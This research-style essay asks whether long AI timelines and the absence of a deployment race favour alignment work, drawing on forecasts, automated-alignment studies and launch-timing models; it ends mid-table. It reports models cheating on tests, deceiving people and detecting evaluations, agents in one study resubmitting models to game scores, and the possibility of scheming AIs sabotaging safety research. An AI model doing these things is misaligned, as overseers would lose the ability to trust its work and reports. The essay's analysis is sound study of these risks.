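# Do long AI timelines and the absence of a deployment race favour safety work?

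## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. The people who work in it and fund it have to decide where effort will do the most good, which depends on facts about the future that nobody knows yet. Two come up constantly in discussions of strategy: how many years remain before AI is powerful enough to transform civilisation, and whether the companies and governments building it will be racing one another when it is.

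A common view holds that work aimed directly at making advanced AI safe achieves the most when such AI is still many years away and no race pushes its developers to deploy early. On this view, other ways of improving the outcome deserve more of the effort when time is short or a race is under way.

The second sentence matters in practice because someone who accepts it, and then becomes convinced that powerful AI is two years away, has a reason to leave alignment research and do something else.

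### The terms

In this literature, a timeline is the time until transformative AI exists. Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, or to take over if it is misaligned. Alignment is the work of making a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned.

The timeline that matters for safety work ends when developers can no longer build the work's results into the systems that pose the danger. Forecasters often use other endpoints. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that people confuse with one another: when a system has some particular capability, when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and when AIs are visibly in charge. The endpoint for safety work could come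 well before any visible takeover.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, includes two more. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task. Only the last comes close to transformative AI as defined above, but forecasters watch the earlier ones because AI that does AI research could considerably shorten the time to transformative AI.

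A deployment race is rivalry that leads developers to shorten the testing and waiting between having a system and putting it to use. It differs from a capabilities race, in which rivals compete to have the stronger system first. A capabilities race shortens the years before the system exists, so its effect is already included in the timeline. A deployment race shortens the weeks or months afterwards, when developers could test the system itself instead of a weaker predecessor. Either race can occur without the other. Two laboratories might build at full speed and then both spend a year testing before release, or they might build slowly and release each system as soon as it works.

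"Putting to use" includes use inside the company. Lifland and colleagues warn about a developer that lets a misaligned AI researcher build its own successors, which requires no public release.

A lead is the distance between the front-runner and the next developer, in time or in capability. A front-runner twelve months ahead can in principle spend most of a year on testing and still deploy first, but a two-week lead leaves almost no time for this. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese developers trailed the best models by about seven months on a composite index of capability. Theft could erase a lead of that size. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

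Safety-focused interventions are efforts whose direct aim is to make advanced AI less likely to cause catastrophe, such as alignment research, tests for dangerous behaviour and safety standards. They compete for people and money with at least four other strategies:

- Slowing AI development down. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* makes the case for taking this option seriously. Its author has no strong view on whether anyone should try it, but thinks the naive first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and objects that people in AI safety have tended to dismiss the idea before examining it.
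- Gaining influence over leading developers, for instance by taking senior jobs there or advising their boards, so that cautious people have a say when the company decides whether to deploy.
- Helping a careful developer win, on the theory that somebody will build the first transformative system and it had better be someone who tests it properly.
- Improving the future given that humanity avoids catastrophe. The question here is how good a surviving civilisation turns out to be, including who holds power in it and who shares in the gains.

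These categories overlap in practice. A slowdown competes with alignment research for funding, and it also hands alignment researchers more time.

### The reasoning

The case for the claim has four steps.

1. Alignment takes time. Part of this is serial time, calendar time that extra staff cannot compress because one step must finish before the next can start.
2. Long timelines supply that time. Researchers with thirty years can complete sequences of work that researchers with three years cannot.
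3. Rivalry uses the time up and stops developers from applying what researchers have found.
4. So safety work pays best where time is long and rivalry is absent.

Step 3 contains two separate mechanisms. A developer that fears a rival will overtake it may cut testing short. It may also refuse to accept the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. In that case, a good safety technique can be known across the industry and still make no difference to the system that gets built. If the problem is too little time, researchers need to work on whatever they can finish soonest, but if developers won't adopt existing techniques, researchers do better to reduce the alignment tax of those techniques.

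Steps 1 to 3 concern what the whole field can accomplish. Step 4 concerns what an additional piece of work accomplishes and how it compares with other uses of the same effort, so it needs two more assumptions. The first is that the extra years don't attract so much safety work from other people that the next researcher adds little. The second is that calm conditions don't improve those other uses as much as they improve safety research. Neither assumption is obviously true, and people who state the claim casually tend to leave both out.

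### Three readings of "favour"

The claim that long timelines and the absence of a race "favour" safety work can mean that such worlds are safer, that an extra unit of safety work does more good in them, or that safety work ranks above the alternatives in them. An invented example with two worlds, and the same sum of money to spend in each, is enough to show that these three claims differ.

| | Thirty years, no race | Three years, race |
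|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with no extra spending | 5% | 50% |
| Reduction if the money goes to safety work | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |
| Reduction if the money goes to slowing development | 0.5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

The calm world is far safer, so the first reading is true. The second is false, since the money spent on safety work removes four times as much risk in the hurried world. The third is true because safety work is a better use of money than the alternative in the calm world but a worse one in the hurried world. A funder who knew only that safety work wins its comparison in the calm world might wrongly conclude from these numbers that safety spending removes the most risk there. Other numbers would give other answers, and which numbers are realistic depends on how alignment research works, which is open to argument.

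Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* distinguishes how likely a timeline is from what it calls leverage, the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline turns out to be the real one. A decision depends on both. If a funder gives the hurried world in the table a 10% chance and the calm one 90%, safety work aimed at the hurried world has an expected value of 0.4 points and safety work aimed at the calm world 0.9, so the funder could agree that leverage is higher in the hurried world and still prepare for the calm one.

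### Where the claim comes from

No single text appears to state the whole claim. People assemble it from parts, and the parts have different origins.

Two of them come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a race dynamic in which a project that fears a rival will overtake it has a motive to spend less on safety. He also argued that humanity would do better to have the means of controlling a superintelligent system before it has the system, which is a reason to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones. A later arrival leaves more time to work out how to control the system, but Bostrom noted that humanity stays exposed to its other dangers in the meantime.

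In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On this account, a race would make time for safety precautions scarce even after many years of development.

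OpenAI's remedy was a commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter also promises safety research, but this commitment is, in the vocabulary above, a plan to help a careful developer win. It was meant for the conditions in which, according to the claim, safety work loses ground to its alternatives. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, and it is hard to be there without joining the capabilities race.

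OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later restated the commitment and presented it, along with a cap on shareholder returns, as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI seems to have since dropped the commitment. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 reverse its earlier position on avoiding competition with rival laboratories.

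Others have reasoned from the second half of the claim, which concerns what to do when conditions are bad. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, LintzA (2025) argued that recent changes had together made many AI governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical safety strategies too. These changes included shorter timelines, heavy spending on data centres and more use of AI systems inside the companies that build them.

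Forethought's note comes closest to the claim's first half, that long timelines favour safety work. Replying to people who think very short timelines offer more leverage, Forethought points out that longer timelines let the field build up resources before the critical period. But the note compares timelines, and the absence of a race is a separate condition.

### How long is "long"?

Current forecasts run from about one year to several decades. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. An undated snapshot of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the general system. *Experts and Superforecasters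 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports longer timelines from a survey of April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, gave a median year of 2047. On these figures, a short timeline is one to four years and a long one is twenty or more.

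Differences of definition explain some of this spread, but probably not most of it. The dates of the forecasts matter too. The institute's survey closed six months before the report that led the AI Futures group to revise its forecasts. That report was published on 5 November by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from its own AI models. In forecasts less than three months old, even the most aggressive forecaster among Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought one member's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

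Outsiders cannot check much of the METR finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is in the right direction, but still gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

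Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters were among the groups that had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to move the 2050 median slightly earlier, though an 18-month record is weak evidence about a forecast that spans a quarter of a century.

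Since August, the AI Futures dates have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group's one-year timeline therefore applies if developers are already hurrying, and agreement among them or government action would lengthen it. The claim treats time and rivalry as separate conditions, but these forecasts combine a short timeline with hurried development.

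## How much time does solving alignment need?

Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a small team one year and depends on the result of the previous one. The team finishes in ten years. Hiring five times as many people wouldn't cut this to two years, because nobody can begin step seven until step six is solved. The larger team could finish in two years only if the steps were independent.

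Most projects combine work that must be done in sequence with work that people can share. If a project would take ten years, and five of those years must run in sequence while any number of people can share the rest, five times the staff would finish in six years, with five for the sequence and then one for the rest. An unlimited staff would still need five years. Calendar time matters separately from the number of researchers only to the extent that the work is serial, and people disagree about how serial alignment research is.

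### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, applied this distinction to the field in 2022. He imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 competent people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. Those four can also be done in parallel, so the whole problem takes at least 25 years. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the first kind of work. Soares was responding to researchers who defended their work on AI capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment even more.

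Soares chose the numbers for illustration, but he does think the serial part is large, based on the history of mathematics and physics. In his reading, these fields often develop around concepts that are slightly wrong, and replacing those concepts takes a new generation trained enough to see the problem and young enough to try another approach. A field that has to go through this three times won't manage it in five years on any budget. He places theories of how minds work at the serial end and the study of how existing systems behave at the parallel end, since thousands of people can make observations at the same time.

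Critics replied that his examples all come from theory, which is about the most serial work people do, and that engineering speeds up greatly with more money and staff, as it did in wartime. Defenders of the model answered that adding engineers helps only once somebody knows what to build, and that in alignment nobody did. That was a fair description in 2022, but much alignment research now consists of training a model, measuring its behaviour and adjusting the training, which is much closer to engineering. This weakens the case for a 25-year minimum, though it is unclear whether methods found this way will work on systems more capable than the people who test them.

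### What would five more years buy?

Extra time helps only if it lets the field reach a solution it would otherwise reach too late. If a dangerous system will arrive in *T* years and alignment takes *N* years, five more years matter only when *N* lies between *T* and *T* + 5. On Soares's numbers, delaying the system from year 3 to year 8 yields none of the serial results, while delaying it from year 21 to year 26 yields all of them.

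For someone unsure of *N*, the number of years alignment needs, the chance of finishing in time rises gradually with the time available. For example, a person might think alignment needs between 1 and 64 years, with each doubling in that range equally likely. They would then put the chance of finishing at about 17% with two years available and 47% with seven. Adding the same five years to a twenty-year timeline raises the chance from 72% to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can believe that alignment may take decades and still think extra years are worth most when few are available.

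Researchers would give very different values for *N*. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the problem is far beyond present methods. In their view, five more years of the same research would achieve almost nothing, and a delay is worthwhile if people use it to try something very different or extend it into a much longer halt.

Anthropic has described a range of possibilities for how hard alignment is, from easy to nearly impossible. Five more years would help most if the difficulty is in the middle of that range. If alignment is easy, existing techniques will be enough. If it is nearly impossible, five more years won't produce a solution, although they might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade developers to stop.

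Several researchers have recently come to think alignment is easier than they once did. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. By his estimate, five more years of research could reduce the risk by at most 5–8 percentage points, which is still a lot for a risk of extinction.

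Two developments explain much of the change. Developers now start by training models on huge amounts of human writing, which seems to give the models a fair grasp of human values before anyone tries to teach them those values. Progress has also been gradual enough for developers to make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso relies heavily on the second point, since he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to correct mistakes.

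Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives the clearest statement of the new optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that early in 2025 he was nervous enough to send colleagues a memo about his concerns. Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success, were cheating on tests and deceiving people. By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. His main evidence is automated auditing, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On this measure Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, though he thinks this accounts for little of the improvement.

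Leike, though optimistic, says researchers are still working on "easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce, and that aligning systems too capable for this remains unsolved. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet tested present methods on it. On this view, five more years with models like today's would help researchers refine what already works but teach them less about what may fail. A few months with systems just past human ability could be more useful, if developers held back from anything stronger during that time.

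Alignment also has to improve faster than the stakes rise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post that sketches its author's intuitions, argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. If both trends continue, the gap could be wider after five more years. The extra years would help if capability grew more slowly while alignment kept its pace, or if people put more into safety. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks putting more into safety would help a lot. Transformer reports his view that political will for international coordination, along with heavy investment in safety, could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

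### If AI does the research

All these estimates become harder to use if AI systems take over the work. A hundred extra people can't speed up ten one-year steps that must be done in order, but an AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a human might finish them in a year.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to align superintelligent AI within four years. Leike explained on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP that the team meant to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem. In his 2026 essay he still argues that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, and that they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well.

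The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the reasoning in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans can build the superintelligence, they can also build the MVP. Even if they can't build the superintelligence on their own, they might be able to build an MVP, which could then help with the remaining work. Carlsmith used to worry about how hard alignment would be for humans working alone, but he concludes that this was the wrong question.

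Automation can shorten research only so far. Standard growth models let technology advance as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work on it, which the economist Phil Trammell finds implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research is also partly sequential, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

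Trammell writes about technological progress in general, and the limit would also slow capabilities research. Its effect on safety therefore depends on whether safety or capabilities research has the longer sequences, which nobody has measured.

### What automated researchers have done so far

The best evidence so far comes from an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models with two to seven billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards).

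Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, choose a training method, write a short paper describing it and submit the code to a monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour the training had closed, averaged over three to five tests. If the model failed to improve on any one test, the whole score was zero. The agents couldn't use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

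The agents improved the models on all ten faults. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

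In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They didn't check whether the improvements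 survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The study's choice of problem matters most for estimating how much time alignment needs. Every fault in the study already had tests, and one round of trial and error took half an hour of training. Alignment research of this kind can be done in parallel, and the experiment is good evidence that it now needs few resources. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, had already reported that the company's agents outperformed human researchers on another problem with a clear score, which was training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to be different. Some may show up only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback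 is easier to get. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, although the version on Anthropic's research blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Can anyone trust the results?

People eventually have to decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to use, and no test answers that directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could make this decision worse. It argues that the AIs doing this research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they don't scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of their own.

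Alignment is hard to study partly because researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do great harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They then have to combine many findings whose errors may be linked. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a new system, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be one in five if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

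Human research has this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and because training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Scientists usually correct such errors by trying again, but in alignment a mistake might not be noticed until a misaligned system has been released.

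Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he shares much of this worry. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or building the overall case that a system is safe. People have judged conceptual work poorly in the past, as centuries of disagreement in philosophy suggest. He proposes automating empirical research first and using a great deal of it to find out how far people can trust AI with conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the model's help. If a method works on questions like these, whose answers are already known, researchers have some reason to trust it on open questions.

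The two positions differ on the final judgement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that they can't test. Bowkis and colleagues think that judging how far tests carry over to a more capable system is already the hard part, and that existing methods for helping humans supervise AI don't handle linked errors. Leike's experience gives them some support, since his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He replies that researchers can measure success in many areas of alignment and that automating the engineering alone would let them do much more. That would speed up research considerably, but researchers would still need a way to judge when it was good enough.

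Scheming would make AI-assisted alignment research harder, because a scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research may well not be schemers, especially if timelines are fairly short, since they would then resemble current models, which he thinks are probably not scheming. This is a rare argument for short timelines. With longer timelines, developers would have more time to adopt quite different training methods, which might produce systems that are harder to trust.

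### Work that nobody will finish in time

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that if AI can take over alignment research, projects that humans have no hope of completing may still be worth starting. For example, if the field has two years left and a theory of rational agency needs decades of human work, developing part of the theory would still help people direct future AI researchers. People can direct them well only along lines of research that they already understand, so without a partial theory they would have to leave more of the choice of direction to the AI. On Nesov's account, the work keeps its value even if the chance of a long timeline is negligible.

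One objection in the essay's comments was that someone with access to powerful AI has to want the agenda pursued, so a line of research that the leading companies don't respect may never get the computing power it needs. Someone replied that outsiders could pursue it themselves, because companies sell access to their best models. That reply is weaker if companies keep their strongest research systems, or most of their computing power, for their own use. Another commenter agreed that a half-finished theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such work by a factor of ten, since the same hours could go to safety problems in existing systems. A mistaken theory might also mislead the AI researchers.

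The factor of ten is only a guess, but the objection about other uses of the time is strong. Nesov shows that long-term work keeps some value when time is short, though not that it is the best use of that time. His argument favours long-term work that an AI could use immediately, such as a clear statement of an unsolved problem or a good way of recognising a correct solution. Years of partial results that only their author understands would help the AI much less.

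### When most of the progress comes at the end

If alignment research can be automated, the length of the automated period can matter more than the length of the whole timeline. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year and automated ones make twenty. Ten years of human work followed by six months of automated work would give twenty units, half of them from the last six months. Three more months of automated work would then add as much as five more years of human work. Two years of human work followed by a full year of automated work would give 22 units, which is more progress in less than a third of the time.

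These numbers overstate the benefit of automation because they treat every unit of work as equally useful. If automated researchers are fast at work that people can check but unreliable at work that people can't, they will finish the first kind and leave the second largely undone. The earlier years of human research would then matter for the work only people can do, such as finding better ways to test for unfamiliar dangers and to judge research that has no score. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their own agents have nothing to improve against when there is no test for a failure.

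The length of a timeline is therefore a weaker guide to safety than it first seems. A thirty-year timeline could leave only a few weeks between the first AI able to do alignment research and the first AI able to take over, while a five-year timeline could end in a deliberate pause of a year or two. Carlsmith calls holding AI development back "capability restraint" and thinks it remains extremely important even if automating alignment research succeeds, because doing all of that research during a rapid rise in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous. He hopes automation will reduce the need for restraint, but he doesn't think anyone should count on a long timeline to provide the time instead.

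## How long should a developer without rivals wait before deploying?

A developer with no rivals could launch a superintelligent system today or in fifty years without being overtaken. Each year of safety work would make the launch less dangerous, which is a reason to wait. But while the developer waits, people die of diseases that the system might have cured, and the world still faces dangers that don't come from superintelligent AI. How long the developer should wait depends on which of these harms count and how large they are.

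The usual terms, state risk and transition risk, come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, every year that countries keep large nuclear arsenals adds to the chance of a nuclear war. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligent system. Waiting twice as long roughly doubles the state risk. It doesn't add to the transition risk, because the launch happens only once, and it may reduce that risk if people use the time to prepare. A successful launch would also end much of the state risk, since an aligned superintelligent system could help prevent wars and pandemics.

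### A rule for when to stop waiting

Binder (2021) turned this trade-off into a model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls minimalist. The developer cares only about whether humanity survives. A launch produces either an aligned system, which makes humanity safe for good, or a misaligned one, which kills everyone. Until then, something else may destroy humanity at a constant yearly rate λ, so the probability of surviving to year *t* is exp(−λ*t*). If launching today would carry a risk *r*₀, and safety work reduces that risk at a constant rate α, the risk of launching in year *t* is

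*r* = *r*₀ · exp(−α*t*)

Humanity has to survive until the launch, and the launch then has to go well. The probability of both is

exp(−λ*t*) · (1 − *r*)

Waiting slightly longer means that humanity may be destroyed before a launch that would have gone well, which costs λ(1 − *r*). It also lets safety work turn some failures into successes, which gains α*r*. The developer should wait while the gain is larger than the cost, until the risk of launching has fallen to

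*r* = λ / (α + λ)

This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk. A developer that starts with a higher risk waits longer but deploys at the same level of risk.

Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate of 10% a year. The developer should then launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If that risk starts at 50%, this takes about 39 years, and humanity's chance of survival is about 95%, compared with 50% if the developer launches today. If safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 50% a year, the developer should launch sooner, after about 11 years, and at a lower risk of 0.2%.

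With these numbers, raising the rate from 10% to 50% improves a patient developer's chance of success from 95% to 99%. If a rival forces the developer to launch after two years, the same increase improves its chance from 59% to 81%. A patient developer gets the risk down eventually, so faster research mostly saves it time, while a hurried developer has to launch with whatever the research has achieved by the deadline. This comparison assumes that extra effort speeds up research equally in both cases, which may well be false. If it is true, the world without a race is much safer, and safety work makes less difference there.

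Binder's threshold applies only if the risk keeps falling at a steady rate. More generally, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving the year. If research stalled with the launch risk at 10%, the developer should launch, because further waiting would gain nothing. If the background risk never goes away, humanity eventually dies out unless somebody launches, so even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting for ever. The model also leaves out fates worse than extinction, which would be a reason to wait longer if a nearly aligned system could cause them.

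### Which other dangers matter?

The 0.1% is only an illustration. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) tries to compare the risk from AI with the actual dangers that build up while humanity waits. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent system launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks the risk could have been 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk from AI this century at about 10%, but that estimate allows for a lot of future safety work, so McAleese chose a figure between the two.

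He also guesses that each year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve. Research might slow down as the easy problems run out, or speed up as more researchers join and the models they study become more like the dangerous ones. He cannot measure either effect, and assumes that together they leave the rate of progress roughly constant.

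Most of his other figures come from Ord. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. This state risk totals about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the percentage point that a year of alignment research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, humanity could put off superintelligent AI for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

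Other new technologies could reverse this result. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. McAleese combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If an aligned superintelligent system came first, it might get humanity safely through all of these dangers, leaving the arrival of AI as the only dangerous transition to survive. McAleese concludes that hurrying AI might reduce total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI or are becoming more so, and that delay is better otherwise.

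How long to wait depends on how much each risk changes in a year, not on the totals. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.08% a year, about a twelfth of the risk that McAleese expects a year of alignment research to remove. On those numbers, the developer should wait the full fifty years.

The answer changes if much of the danger is concentrated in the near future. Suppose that the entire 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics falls in the coming year, and that launching now carries a 50% risk, which drops by one percentage point with each year of alignment work. Launching now gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. Waiting one year gives 49.3%, which is slightly worse, but waiting two years gives 50.3%. Even if the full 8% risk fell in a single year, waiting would still be better if it allowed five years of alignment work.

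McAleese calls his figures very uncertain but thinks that being right to within a factor of ten is enough. This is true for asteroids and nuclear war, because a 300-fold gap would still be large after a tenfold error. For biotechnology and unforeseen dangers, a tenfold error in the wrong direction would nearly close the gap. The case for waiting also weakens over time if alignment research has diminishing returns, and McAleese expects that another year of research would eventually remove less risk than the other technologies add.

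### Counting the people alive today

Binder's model counts no loss when somebody dies of cancer, because humanity survives. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what is best for the people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them, knowing that the disease will kill them without it.

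He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. With superintelligent AI, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

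(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligent AI would give people a longer average life than never launching it, provided the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is never to launch, but a developer that can reduce the risk by waiting has a better option.

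When Bostrom allows the developer to wait, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + α)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are those two death rates. Because *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's rule with the yearly death rate in place of the yearly risk of extinction. That single change raises the figure from 0.1% to 2.5%.

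The table applies both rules to a starting risk of 50%. In it, a 10% fall means exactly 10% over the year, as in Bostrom. Binder's continuous rates produce a slightly smaller fall over a year, so his waits in the table are a little shorter than the 39 and 11 years above.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Binder's rule, with 0.1% yearly extinction risk | Bostrom's basic model |
|---|---|---|
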